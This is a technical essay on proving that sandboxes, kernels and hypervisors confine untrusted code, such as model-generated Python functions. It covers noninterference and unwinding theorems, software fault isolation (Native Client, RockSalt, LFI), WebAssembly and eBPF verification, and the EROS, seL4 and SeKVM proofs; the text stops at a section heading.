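Mediation makes it possible to prove a claim about every program. *System M* (Jia, Sen and colleagues, 2015) expresses this reasoning as a rule of logic called CONFINE. Suppose a program can act on shared data only by calling a fixed set of interfaces. If every interface preserves some invariant (a condition that each step leaves true), then the program can't break the invariant, whatever its code is. The person writing the proof therefore has to examine only the interfaces, not the program.

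Jia and colleagues used the rule to verify the design of Memoir, a system that protects the stored state of services supplied by possibly malicious parties. They proved from the interfaces alone that a service can't put the machine's security chip into a state that would later let an adversary read protected memory. To prove that the service doesn't leak a secret key, they also needed information about its code. They showed that the service was identical to the one originally installed and assumed that the original doesn't leak. No one can make that assumption about a function that a model has just generated.

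The list of operations also has to be complete. Schneider points out that a rule about sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Lampson had the same problem with listing channels. In a proof, though, the model contains a definite list of operations that a reviewer can compare with the real machine.

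Goguen and Meseguer insisted that, besides proving properties of a design, somebody must verify that the code follows it, including in its handling of interrupts and memory maps. The usual technique is **refinement**, proving that everything the code can do corresponds to something the design allows. Nemati (2017), in *Secure System Virtualization*, verified the isolation properties of a high-level model of a hypervisor's memory management, then used refinement, partly automated, to show that the machine code has them too. Verifying the machine code removes the need to trust the compiler.

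### Four kinds of theorem

The confinement claim can take several forms, which rule out different leaks. The notation mostly follows Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992). Let s₀ be the start state, step(s, a) be the state that results from action a in state s, and run(s, α) be the state after the sequence of actions α, starting from s. The domain of a, written dom(a), is the program or user that performs it.

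An **isolation invariant** is a condition I on states such that

I(s₀) holds, and I(s) ⇒ I(step(s, a)) for every state s and action a.

By induction, the invariant I then holds after every sequence of actions. The designer must choose I so that, in every state that satisfies it, the program's next access falls inside the sandbox. On the example server, the proof would show that the function cannot read the key or write a file for an accomplice.

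An **integrity** theorem concerns changes only. Let contents(s, n) be the value stored at location n in state s, and let alter(u) be the set of locations that program u may change. The theorem is

n ∉ alter(dom(a)) ⇒ contents(step(s, a), n) = contents(s, n).

Under this condition, a program can change a location only if it has permission to do so. This would protect the server's files and its record of which tests passed. But it doesn't restrict reading, so a function could still read the key and return it as its answer.

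**Noninterference**, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced, protects secrecy. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. In Rushby's formulation, output(s, a) is the result that action a returns in state s, and purge(α, u) is the sequence α with every action deleted that belongs to a program forbidden to influence u. The system is secure if, for every α and a,

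output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

Whoever performs a therefore gets the same result as if the forbidden programs had never run.

As Noce (2026) explains, checking this definition directly means considering the outputs after sequences of any length. **Unwinding conditions** replace it with checks on single actions. For each program u, the person writing the proof defines a relation s ~ᵤ t, meaning that states s and t look the same to u. Rushby then requires three things:

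- Output consistency: if two states look the same to u, each of u's actions returns the same result in both.
- Local respect: if the policy forbids dom(a) to influence u, then s ~ᵤ step(s, a), so the action changes nothing that u can see.
- Step consistency: if s ~ᵤ t, then step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(t, a), so no action makes a hidden difference visible.

These conditions are enough because the full run and the purged one start in the same state and keep looking the same to u. A permitted action happens in both runs, and step consistency keeps them looking the same to u. A forbidden action happens only in the full run, and local respect ensures that u can't see its effect. The final states therefore look the same to u, so by output consistency u's next action returns the same result in both. Rushby also proved a converse, that every secure system has relations that meet the three conditions.

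Step consistency also protects a secret that was in memory from the start. If two starting states differ only in the key and look the same to the function, they continue to look the same to it. A server action that copied the key into the function's inputs would violate this condition.

Rushby used the unwinding theorem to connect noninterference with ordinary access control. If a system correctly enforces a fixed table of which locations each program may observe and alter, it satisfies noninterference when two conditions also hold for all programs u and v. If the policy allows u to influence v, v must be allowed to observe every location that u can. If u can alter a location that v can observe, the policy must allow u to influence v. The table has to cover every place that can hold information. Rushby notes that two operations in a well-known earlier security model allowed leaks because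 the model did not count the access table itself as something a program could observe. Lampson's leak 5, which signals through file locks, exploits the same type of omission.

Noninterference as defined above is too strict for the example server. The function has to influence the server, which reads its return value, and the server has to influence its customers, but the function must not influence the customers in any other way. If the definition forbids the function to influence the customers, it also forbids effects that pass through the server, so the server couldn't tell a customer whether the tests passed. Rushby gives the example of an encryption device in which text may reach the network only through the encryption unit or through a bypass for message headers. He adopted Haigh and Young's solution, which deletes a program's earlier actions only if no authorised intermediary acts afterwards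 to pass on their effects.

People have often made mistakes with these policies. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment was wrong, as they later recognised. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was also wrong, and used a proof-checking program to verify his own. Researchers have since objected that the definition he used accepts some systems with flows the policy should forbid. A proof checker can find errors in the reasoning, but people still have to judge whether the definition captures what they want.

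The last type of theorem sets **limits on authority**. If P_Q[u, o] is the set of rights that program u has to object o in configuration Q, and bound(u, o) is the most it should ever have, the claim is

P_Q[u, o] ⊆ bound(u, o) for every configuration Q reachable from the start.

Harrison and colleagues studied this question for all systems, but here it concerns only one. Researchers have proved results of this type about models of EROS and seL4, two kernels that control access with capabilities. The theorem could show that the function never acquires the right to open the key file. It wouldn't rule out that a program that already has that right could read the file and pass on its contents.

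The table compares the four, using the numbers from Lampson's list of leaks.

| Theorem | Rules out on the example server | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation invariant | Reading the key; leaving data in a file or message for another program (1 to 3) | Data left in reused memory (0), the test report (4), file locks (5) and timing (6) |
| Integrity | Changing the server's files or the record of passed tests | Reading the key and returning it |
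| Noninterference | Any effect that an unauthorised observer can see in the model, including reused memory and locks (0 to 3 and 5) | Whatever the policy lets through in the test report (4); timing, if the model has no clock (6) |
| Limits on authority | Acquiring the right to open the key file | Receiving the key from a program that has that right |

None of the four keeps the server available to its customers. That needs separate limits on time and memory.

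### A machine with sixteen cells

A very small machine is enough to show how such a proof works. It has 16 memory cells, numbered 0 to 15. The sandboxed program owns cells 8 to 11, and cell 3 contains a key. A special register called base contains 8. The program also has some ordinary registers of its own, and three kinds of instruction:

- *compute* sets an ordinary register to any value that the program can calculate from its registers;
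- *load x* copies the cell at address base + (x mod 4) into an ordinary register;
- *store x* copies an ordinary register into the cell at address base + (x mod 4).

The program can choose x freely. Lightweight Fault Isolation, which confines real machine code, also restricts memory accesses to a fixed region by controlling how programs form addresses.

The claim is that no sequence of instructions reads or changes a cell outside 8 to 11. The invariant I is that base equals 8 and every cell outside 8 to 11 still has its starting value.

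*Start.* Base contains 8 and nothing has run yet, so I holds.

For the inductive step, suppose I holds before the next instruction. If the instruction is a compute, it changes only an ordinary register. If it is a load or a store, x mod 4 is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and base is 8, so the address is 8, 9, 10 or 11. A load then changes only an ordinary register, and a store changes only a cell that the program owns. None of the three instructions changes base, so I still holds afterwards.

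By induction, the invariant I holds after any number of instructions, so every load and store stays within cells 8 to 11. Loops and branches need no separate treatment, since they only determine which sequence of instructions the machine runs. The proof doesn't depend on what the program is for or how skilled its author is. It also establishes integrity, because the cells outside the sandbox never change. The key stays secret from the program because, if two start states differ only in cell 3, every instruction has the same effect on the program's registers and cells in both. This property is called step consistency.

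Even here, the code can differ from the model. In mathematics and in Python, −1 mod 4 is 3, but C's remainder operator gives −1. If a programmer built the machine in C with that operator and allowed negative values of x, then x = −1 would produce address 7, which is outside the sandbox, even though the proof about the model would still be correct.

Adding an instruction *setbase v*, which sets base to v, makes the induction fail, because the induction relies on no instruction changing base. In a state where I holds, *setbase 0* produces a state where base is 0 and I is false, and *load 3* then reads the key.

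Suppose the proof had used a simpler invariant, that the program has not yet accessed any cell outside 8 to 11. Setbase would preserve it, since setbase doesn't access memory, but the proof would fail one instruction later, at the load, because the simpler invariant doesn't fix the value of base. It would fail there even on the original machine, which is secure. An invariant has to include everything that later steps rely on, and finding one is often the hardest part of a proof.

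A designer could fix the machine by reserving setbase for a trusted kernel, and would then have to prove that the kernel restores base to 8 before the program resumes. Ordinary software gains features like setbase all the time. One example is the new kind of class that broke Python's rexec module, which had no proof that would have failed and exposed the problem.

The next example removes setbase again and adds a second program, which owns cells 12 to 15 and has its own base of 12. The policy forbids the sandboxed program from influencing the second program. Both programs get an instruction, *readclock*, that copies the value of a shared clock into an ordinary register. The clock counts the total number of instructions the two programs have completed.

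Isolation still holds because readclock doesn't access a memory cell or change either base. The proof needs only one more easy case, and each program still stays within its own four cells. Noninterference, however, fails. Suppose the sandboxed program performs five instructions, and then the second program reads the clock and gets 5. Deleting the five forbidden actions, as the definition requires, changes the reading to 0. Local respect fails because each instruction of the sandboxed program changes a clock that the second program can read.

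The sandboxed program can use the shared clock to send a message. In each turn it performs ten instructions for a 0 and twenty for a 1, and the second program compares the clock before and after each turn. This is a simplified, noiseless version of Lampson's leak 6. Giving each program a private clock that counts only its own instructions would restore noninterference.

Real processors contain many things that behave like the shared clock, and a proof covers only those that its model includes. Nemati found an attack that breaches isolation by measuring the effects of the processor's cache, the small fast memory that programs share. The attack invalidates proofs about software that rely on a processor model without caches. Nemati's remedy was to add countermeasures and to include the data cache in the security properties to be proved.

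### What the example server lacks

The example server has none of the seven parts in a usable form. The largest gap is the model. A proof about the syntax check, the import allowlist and the reduced built-ins would need a **formal semantics** of Python, a mathematical definition of what every Python program does, as exact as the definitions of load and store on the small machine. Python's reference manual explains the language's behaviour in English. A formal version would have to cover every built-in type, all the introspection features and error handling for the exact interpreter version the server runs.

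The proof would also have to cover the compiled C code in the allowlisted libraries, because after a memory error there, Python's rules no longer determine what the program does. The server's operator has no formal definition of all this behavior. Writing one would be an enormous project, and part of it would have to be redone for each new release.

The policy exists only as a few sentences. It permits the function to read its arguments but doesn't specify whether this includes every object reachable from them. It permits a return value but sets no limit on its length. It also leaves open whether the pass marks in the test report count as an authorised output.

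Nobody has defined the start state either. It includes the modules Python has already loaded, the process's environment variables and any open files. Linux programs often create a new process by copying the current one. If the server reads the key before copying itself, the function starts with a copy of the key in its own process's memory, and rules about opening files can't protect the key.

A formal proof would have to show that any function passing the syntax check stays within the policy. Given pysandbox's record, this is probably false, so the operator would have to put the key out of the function's reach before attempting a proof.

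Mediation is missing because nothing on the server checks system calls. Even a perfect proof about the syntax check would cover only which texts the check accepts. A second proof would still have to connect those texts to what the interpreter does with them.

Nobody has proved that the running interpreter, libraries and Linux kernel behave as any model of them would require. Nobody has written down the assumptions either. They would include the processor's behaviour, the versions of all this software and the permissions on the key file, and an operator could change several of them with a routine update.

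Much of this difficulty comes from trying to prove confinement inside Python. A proof about a kernel or hypervisor can instead treat the interpreter, its libraries and the generated function together as one arbitrary program. The proof only has to consider the operations through which that program can affect anything else, by the same reasoning as in Jia and colleagues' rule. It needs a model of the processor and of the requests that the kernel or hypervisor accepts, but no semantics of Python. A bug in a numerical library could still give the function complete control of its own process, but the theorem would already cover every instruction the function could then execute.

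## Can a checker for untrusted machine code or bytecode be proved sound?

**Software fault isolation** can confine an untrusted program within an ordinary process, without using a kernel or hypervisor as the boundary. A compiler translates the program so that every memory access stays in one region, and a small checker examines the resulting machine code before the host runs it. If the checker is sound, the host doesn't have to trust the program's author or the compiler.

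The in-process sandboxes for Python and JavaScript failed, but machine code is easier to restrict because it has no objects, only registers and numbered memory cells, and manufacturers document what each instruction does. The checker has to examine loads, stores, jumps and system calls, but it can ignore what the program computes.

### Forcing every address into one region

Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues developed the technique in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993) for applications that load other people's modules, such as a database with extra data types. Each untrusted module gets two segments of the process's memory, one for code and one for data, and all addresses in a segment begin with the same bits. The compiler inserts two instructions before any store or jump whose target can't be determined before the code runs. The first clears the leading bits of the target address,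 and the second sets them to the segment's.

Suppose addresses have four decimal digits and the module's data segment runs from 7000 to 7999. Stores to 7042 and 3042 both go to 7042. The second store damages the module's own data but leaves the host's data at 3042 unharmed. This is the same method as on the sixteen-cell machine, where every address was base + (x mod 4).

A hostile module could jump past the inserted instructions and straight to the store. Wahbe and colleagues therefore make the store take its address from a reserved register that only the inserted instructions may change. Even after such a jump, the register still contains an address in the module's segment. The checker finds every instruction that changes a reserved register and rejects the module unless the register is valid again before the module can use it. The module also can't make system calls directly. It has to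 call trusted code elsewhere in the process, which checks whether the system call is safe.

The main attraction was speed. On one test machine, a call into an isolated module and back took about 1.1 microseconds, while sending a byte to another process and back took about 205. The inserted instructions slowed programs by 4.3 per cent on average when they restricted only stores and jumps. Restricting reads as well raised the average to 21.8 per cent, so the standard version left reads unrestricted. It protected the host's integrity but not its secrets, so a module on the example server could have read an API key anywhere in the server's memory.

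### Native Client and RockSalt

Google applied the technique to compiled programs from arbitrary websites. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a version for x86 processors, which most desktop computers used. Instructions on these processors vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of one, the processor reads the remaining bytes as a different instruction, possibly a forbidden one that the checker never saw.

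Native Client's checker therefore required that no instruction cross a 32-byte boundary, and that every jump to a computed address first round the address down to a multiple of 32. Such jumps then always landed on an instruction the checker had examined. The program also couldn't modify its code after loading. Native Client limited memory accesses with segment registers, a processor feature that restricts a program to a range of addresses, and the checker rejected any instruction that could change these registers.

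Yee and colleagues included a short proof that an accepted program can reach only instructions the checker has examined. The proof covered the checker's design, but not the C program of fewer than 600 statements that implemented it. They believed this inner sandbox was robust, but added an outer one that filtered system calls as defence in depth. The precaution was sensible, as *RockSalt*, by Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, reports that a contest run by Google showed attackers could exploit bugs in early versions of the checker. In 2012, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues built a replacement with a machine-checked proof.

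Morrisett and colleagues first used Coq, a program that checks proofs, to write a model of part of the x86 that defines what more than 70 instructions do. The new checker needed only about 80 lines of Coq, plus tables that Coq generated from a description of the permitted instructions. They proved that if the checker accepts a program and the host loads it correctly, the program reads and writes only its own data segments and runs only its own code. The invariant is that the segment registers keep their starting values and the code does not change after it is checked. Computed jumps complicated the proof because the checker treats the rounding instruction and the jump as a pair, so the proof also has to cover a program that has run the first but not the second.

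Morrisett and colleagues assumed that any model of such a complicated processor would contain mistakes, so they compared their model with a real processor on more than ten million executed instructions. The tests missed one wrong bit in a rarely used form of a common instruction. The researchers found the error when they tried and failed to prove that no sequence of bytes could stand for two different instructions.

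The proof didn't cover the version intended for actual use, which Morrisett and colleagues translated by hand from the Coq checker into fewer than 100 lines of C. The C version was easier to integrate with Native Client, and they accepted the risk of a mistake in the translation. In tests, it agreed with Google's checker on more than 2,000 small generated programs. RockSalt took 0.24 seconds to check a program compiled from about 200,000 lines of C, compared with 0.90 seconds for Google's checker. But it didn't support floating-point instructions, which numerical libraries depend on. In 2017 Google announced that it was phasing out Native Client in most of Chrome in favour of WebAssembly.

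### Checking every ARM64 instruction

*Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) introduced LFI, a newer system for running tens of thousands of sandboxes in one process. LFI originally targeted ARM64, the processor design in most phones. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (Sotoudeh and Yedidia, 2025) proved that no program accepted by LFI's checker can read or write memory outside its sandbox.

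Each sandbox is a block of 4 GiB (2³² bytes) that starts at a multiple of 4 GiB. LFI reserves two registers, x21 for the sandbox's starting address and x18 for the address of a memory access. Leaving aside some special cases, the checker accepts a program only if it meets three conditions:

- no instruction changes x21;
- the only instruction that changes x18 sets it to the start of the sandbox plus the lower 32 bits of some other register;
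- every load and store takes its address from x18.

If the sandbox starts at 20 GiB and the program tries to access the address 100 bytes past 36 GiB, the access goes to the address 100 bytes past 20 GiB instead.

The special cases mostly concern the edges of the sandbox. An eight-byte load starting at the sandbox's last byte would read past the end. Some instructions also use the stack pointer (the register that marks the top of the program's working storage) and then move it slightly, which can leave it just outside the sandbox. LFI's runtime, the trusted program that loads and starts sandboxes, therefore leaves 4 GiB of address space empty on each side. The processor stops any program that accesses this empty space, so the stack pointer can't drift across it to the host's memory.

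Sotoudeh and Yedidia needed only about 20 lines to write the invariant I in the language of their solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. It has four parts:

- x21 contains the sandbox's starting address;
- x18 and the stack pointer are inside the sandbox or within 128 MiB of its edges;
- the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, is inside the sandbox;
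- x30, which holds return addresses, points inside the sandbox or to one of three entry points to the runtime.

The claim is that, for every accepted instruction a and every state s in which I holds,

no access by a outside the sandbox succeeds, and either a stops the program or I(step(s, a)) holds.

By induction, as on the sixteen-cell machine, a program that starts in a suitable state stays in its sandbox until it stops. The order of its instructions does not matter, because the checker is just a list of permitted instructions. LFI's developers had made this possible by removing optimisations that depended on the order, and they found that doing so reduced speed only slightly.

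The proof could therefore deal with one instruction at a time. Every ARM64 instruction is 32 bits long, so there are only 2³² possible ones, or about 4.3 billion. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the checker on all of them. For each one it accepted, they used a formal specification of ARM64 to express the instruction's effect as a formula, and the solver searched every starting state for one in which I held and the instruction caused a violation. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two variants, one with 4 GiB gaps around the sandboxes and one that packs them more tightly.

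Sotoudeh and Yedidia found no bugs in the checker, but did find inaccuracies and missing details in LFI's written specification, including how programs call the runtime. Earlier versions of the checker were unsound, and they admit they hadn't realised that certain permitted instructions could change registers in unexpected ways. Such mistakes are easy to make when compiling a list from such a large instruction set, and the enumeration finds them. The method also runs the real checker, so it avoids RockSalt's gap between Coq and C, at least for verdicts on single instructions.

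### What the LFI proof leaves out

The proof's largest omission is the runtime, which sets up the memory, gives the registers their starting values and carries out the program's requests to the operating system. The proof assumes that the runtime does all of this correctly. The runtime in LFI's original form had about 4,000 lines of code, compared with 323 for the checker. If the runtime opened the key file for a generated function, the function could read the key without violating the theorem.

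Sotoudeh and Yedidia also had to edit the processor specification because their tools failed on its definitions of atomic instructions, which let several threads update shared data without interfering with each other. They disabled the code that caused the failures, since the proof wasn't concerned with race conditions. This probably doesn't weaken the result much, because one thread can't change another's registers. But the theorem is about the edited specification, and it also depends on the tools that turned the specification into formulas. As far as they knew, ARM doesn't always guarantee whether a processor detects that part of an access is forbidden before or after it performs the other parts, so the proof cautiously assumes that detection always comes last.

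LFI has changed since then. Yedidia (2026) reports in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, an abstract for a March 2026 talk, that LFI's compiler support is being added to LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, and that there are plans to use LFI for Android's media software. According to LLVM's documentation, LFI now reserves x27 and x28 instead of x21 and x18, which a new run of the proof could easily accommodate. It is harder to accommodate another change, which lets a program load an unchecked value into x30 and correct it just before the next jump. A checker that looks at instructions one at a time can't tell whether the correction will follow, so the 2025 argument doesn't apply unchanged. For x86-64 processors, the documentation still lists rewriting of memory accesses as not implemented.

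An operator also can't tell from the name "LFI" alone which protection a product provides. Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues, in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, measured a slowdown of about 7 per cent on ARM64 with full isolation, and about 2 per cent in a mode that restricts stores and jumps but not reads. The faster mode has the same weakness as the standard 1993 version, and on the example server it would leave any key in the process's memory readable.

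### WebAssembly

WebAssembly programs arrive as portable bytecode instead of machine code. The receiving computer checks the bytecode and usually compiles it for its own processor. As Perrone and Romano (2024) describe in *WebAssembly and Security*, a program, called a module, keeps its data in a linear memory, which is an array of bytes. The bytecode can refer to data there only by its position in the array. A module can compute a position past the end, so each access is subject to a bounds check, and a failed check stops the program. A module also declares its imports, and it can call a host function only if the host supplies that function as an import.

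Unlike Python, WebAssembly has a formal semantics. In *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (2018), Conrad Watt used a proof assistant to show that the language is type safe. A module that passes the standard checks never reaches a state where the semantics defines no next step, such as an addition with only one number to add. Watt also found several problems in the official specification.

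Type safety is a property of the language, however, and the processor runs whatever the compiler produced. Other projects have verified parts of the machinery that runs a module:

- vWasm (2022) is a verified compiler. It translates WebAssembly into x86-64 machine code, with a proof that the result stays in its sandbox.
- VeriWasm checks a compiler's output. In *VeriWasm*, Johnson, Thien and colleagues (2021) point out that subtle compiler bugs have broken isolation in practice. Their tool examines the finished machine code for memory isolation, and they proved it sound, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
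- WaVe (2023) is a verified runtime. Its proof covers the functions through which a module reaches files and the network.

An operator would need the output or the compiler verified, and the runtime as well, because a flaw in either can expose the host.

Memory isolation alone also doesn't protect the host when control passes between host and module. Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues (2021), in *Isolation Without Taxation*, give the example of a browser that leaves an encryption key in a processor register when it calls an isolated library. The library can then read the key without accessing the browser's memory. Most systems prevent this with code that saves and clears the registers at each crossing, but this code is slow and hard to write correctly. Kolosick and colleagues worked out conditions under which a plain function call is safe, and extended VeriWasm to check machine code for them.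 The extended tool checked real Firefox libraries in only a few seconds, and it caught earlier flaws in Native Client and WebAssembly systems.

Production systems have failed in each of these places. Two of the examples below come from Wasmtime, a runtime used on servers, and its compiler, Cranelift.

| Part that failed | Example | What a hostile module could do |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Cranelift's address calculations for x86-64, fixed in 2023 | Read and write memory outside its sandbox |
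| Handling of types | Chrome's WebAssembly engine, fixed in 2024 after a hacking contest | Run code of the attacker's choice in the process that displays web pages |
| Runtime's file functions | Wasmtime on Windows, fixed in 2024 | Reach some devices that the file rules should have blocked |
| Code for crossing the boundary | Several flaws that Kolosick and colleagues list in Native Client and WebAssembly systems | Escape, read leaked data or corrupt the host application's state |

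None of these flaws contradicts Watt's theorem, because each was in software the theorem doesn't cover. Researchers have started to verify production compilers. *Artifact Evaluation* (2025) accompanies Arrival, a tool that verifies nearly all the reachable rules Cranelift uses to choose ARM64 instructions. The 2023 flaw was in the corresponding rules for x86-64.

### Linux's eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier is one of the most widely used checkers for untrusted bytecode, and it has no complete soundness proof. eBPF is descended from the packet-filter bytecode that seccomp uses. The kernel runs eBPF programs inside itself, for example to process network traffic or trace system activity, so an eBPF program that escapes has the kernel's privileges.

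LFI forces an address into range while the program runs, whatever the program has computed. The eBPF verifier mostly avoids such run-time corrections. Before the program starts, it follows the possible paths through the code and calculates which values each register could contain. Suppose a program reads entry i of a 16-entry array. The verifier accepts the read if it calculates that i is always between 0 and 15. If one of its arithmetic rules is wrong and i can be 20, the read goes outside the array and nothing stops it. Avoiding run-time corrections makes programs fast, but the verifier has to handle arithmetic, branches and pointers correctly, and it has grown to many thousands of lines of C.

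Several published flaws were of this kind. In 2020 and 2021, researchers showed that errors in the verifier's tracking of 32-bit operations let an ordinary user take over the machine. A 2023 flaw with similar consequences was in the code that skips paths that seem equivalent to ones already examined. The kernel's default configuration now reserves eBPF for privileged users, so the verifier is no longer the main barrier against ordinary users.

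Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues have proved part of the value tracking sound. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2022) covers the verifier's record of which bits in a register are certainly 0, certainly 1 or unknown. It proves the kernel's rules for addition and subtraction sound and supplies a new rule for multiplication, which the kernel adopted. For *Verifying the Verifier* (2023), they generated logical conditions from the kernel's C code and checked the range analysis in 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19. They found new bugs in older versions and proved the analysis in the latest one sound. Because the tool works from the source code, they could repeat the check for each version, which is useful because the verifier changes often. But a correct range analysis wouldn't have prevented the 2023 flaw, which was in how the verifier skips paths.

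LFI may eventually take over some of the kernel's own isolation work. *Kage* (Yedidia, October 2026) presents an experimental system that confines Linux device drivers to LFI sandboxes inside the kernel.

### Running generated Python inside the boundary

None of these checkers can check Python code. To use one on a generated Python function, an operator compiles the Python interpreter, a C program, to WebAssembly or to machine code that LFI's checker accepts. The interpreter and its libraries then become the untrusted program, and the generated function is part of their input.

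The routes between Python objects that defeated pysandbox no longer lead out of the sandbox. Even if a function recovers every forbidden built-in or exploits a bug in the interpreter's C code, it can reach only the memory that the interpreter can reach. The built-in that opens files depends on the runtime to open them, and the runtime can block access to everything except the libraries and the test inputs. Protecting the host therefore no longer depends on the interpreter's C code, where one exploitable bug was enough to defeat pysandbox. The trusted computing base for protecting the host now consists of the WebAssembly compiler or the checker, the runtime, the operating system and the processor.

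CPython, the standard interpreter, can already run as WebAssembly, and the Pyodide project packages it with numpy and many other libraries. However, sandboxed code can still use whatever imports the host supplies. Pyodide's developers built it for web pages, and it lets Python code use JavaScript objects from its environment. A server running it under Node.js would have to withhold those objects, or the function could use them to reach the host. LFI might suit libraries that run slowly in WebAssembly or are hard to compile to it. Yedidia and colleagues, who developed LFI, report a sandboxing overhead three to ten times smaller than that of leading WebAssembly compilers on ARM64. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin are working with Mozilla to run Firefox's JavaScript engine inside LFI, which is similar to confining a Python interpreter.

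The boundary doesn't protect anything the operator puts inside it. If the test harness runs in the same interpreter as the generated function, the function can read the expected answers or change the record of which tests passed. The server should therefore keep both outside and send in only the arguments. It also has to treat the returned bytes as untrusted, because carelessly converting them into Python objects could run code in the server's unconfined interpreter.

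## Can a kernel or hypervisor be proved to isolate what it runs?

Researchers have proved isolation for several kernels and hypervisors, and in 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) put one with a partial proof into commercial service. But each project verified only some of the software on the machine, and the projects proved different kinds of isolation.

### EROS and its constructor

EROS was an operating system in which a program's only rights were the capabilities it held. Heiser (2002) describes it as a redesign of the earlier system KeyKOS. Jonathan Shapiro, its designer, and Sam Weber published their proof in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000). Of the proofs described here, theirs comes closest to Lampson's original problem of a service that might leak a customer's data to the service's owner.

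In EROS, a trusted program called a constructor creates each new copy of a service. Before creating a copy, a customer can use the constructor to check whether the copy would be confined. The constructor determines this by examining the capabilities the copy would start with, without analysing the service's code.

A capability is safe if it gives the new process no way to write to anything outside. Ordinary read-only access doesn't guarantee this, because a read-only object may contain another capability that permits writing. EROS therefore has *weak* capabilities, and any capability a program fetches through one becomes read-only and weak too. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a capability to a second constructor is also safe if that constructor produces only confined processes.

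*Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) describes the resulting guarantee that a new copy can at first write only to its customer, and only the customer can give it further permissions. The argument is an induction like the one for the sixteen-cell machine. A process can obtain new capabilities only through those it already has, so if none of the starting ones leads to the owner, no later one will, unless the customer supplies it. EROS's rules for passing on rights are also simple enough to avoid the undecidability that Harrison and colleagues found in the general case.

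In the earlier example, the server would be the customer. It would request a new process containing the interpreter and the function, and learn whether the process was confined before giving it any confidential records. The guarantee limits where the function can send information but doesn't limit what it can read. A confined process might hold weak access to the API key and return the key as its answer, which would do no harm until the server passed the answer on. The guarantee also doesn't cover Lampson's leak 6, because a program can vary its load on the processor without a capability to write to anything.

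Shapiro and Weber verified the design of the mechanism, but Shapiro wrote in his 2004 slides that the implementation "is not (and won't be)" verified. In *confinement with endogenous verification* (2005), he mentioned a serious effort to check the real code against the model with automated tools, and accepted that the code might still contain bugs. He thought this was much better than the situation with POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, because he believed POSIX had no comprehensive definition of correct behaviour to check an implementation against.

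### seL4

The developers of seL4 extended the proof to the code. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that manages memory, threads and messages between programs and leaves file systems and most drivers to ordinary processes. Like EROS, it controls access with capabilities. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, by Li, Li and colleagues, puts seL4's verified code at 9,000 lines and the effort at ten person-years.

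The central theorem is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The developers proved it by refinement, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The specification could itself be insecure, so they also proved integrity and confidentiality. Under the project's listed assumptions, the three theorems together show that an application cannot change or learn anything without authorisation.

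Part of any kernel is specific to a processor family, so each family needs its own proof. According to an announcement on the seL4 forum, Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, where functional correctness and integrity were already proved. The project had earlier proved all three for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. For 64-bit x86, the family in most servers, it has published a proof only of functional correctness. A theorem about seL4 may therefore not apply to the machine an operator has.

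The developers have observed no bugs in the verified code, according to NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL*, an account by a member of the AWS verification project. They still test the unverified parts and the assumptions they can't formalise. A kernel this small would have far fewer flaws than Linux even without a proof, but the absence of observed bugs is what one would expect if the theorem is right.

The small size of seL4 is also a drawback for the example server, because a Python interpreter relies on files, network connections and many other Linux services that seL4 doesn't provide. The practical solution is to run a whole Linux system as a guest on the verified kernel, which then acts as a hypervisor.

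### A verified core inside Linux's hypervisor

Li and colleagues started with KVM, a hypervisor that was already in use and that Firecracker also relies on. KVM and the Linux kernel it belongs to total more than two million lines, and KVM was not designed to be verified. In 2021 they published SeKVM, a version for Arm processors split into two parts. KCore, the verified core, has 3,800 lines. KServ contains everything else, including the host Linux kernel, and they assumed in their proof that it was hostile.

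KCore runs at a higher processor privilege than KServ and handles every interaction with a virtual machine. If a hostile guest on SeKVM exploits a simulated disk and takes over KServ, it still has to go through KCore, which blocks access to other guests' private data. On ordinary KVM, the same exploit would give the attacker control of the host kernel and access to every other guest's memory. The theorem holds whatever code KServ contains, by the same reasoning as Jia and colleagues' rule about programs confined to a fixed set of interfaces.

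Machines with several processors made the proof harder. A hypervisor keeps a table for each guest that translates the guest's memory addresses into physical ones. Li and colleagues give an example of a faulty update that briefly enters the wrong physical page in this table and then corrects it. The update holds a lock throughout, so no other software can change the table. But the processor's address-translation hardware ignores software locks, so the same guest, running on a second processor, can use the wrong entry to read another guest's data before the correction. Earlier refinement methods would have accepted this update because it leaves the table in the same final state as a correct one. Li and colleagues therefore developed a form of refinement that also tracks intermediate changes to shared data.

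The noninterference proofs exposed most of the bugs in the first version of KCore. Proving functional correctness had missed them because the code matched an insecure specification. A claim that a kernel is "formally verified" therefore means little unless the reader knows which theorem was proved.

Strict noninterference would also forbid ordinary features, such as sending encrypted data out through a device that KServ controls. The proof replaces each intentional release with a value that doesn't depend on other guests' behaviour, then shows that nothing else leaks. The theorem doesn't apply if a guest releases its own secrets, by choice or by accident. Li and colleagues also exclude side channels, trust the compiler and their model of the processor, and assume that the system starts in a benign state.

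### What AWS separated from its hypervisor

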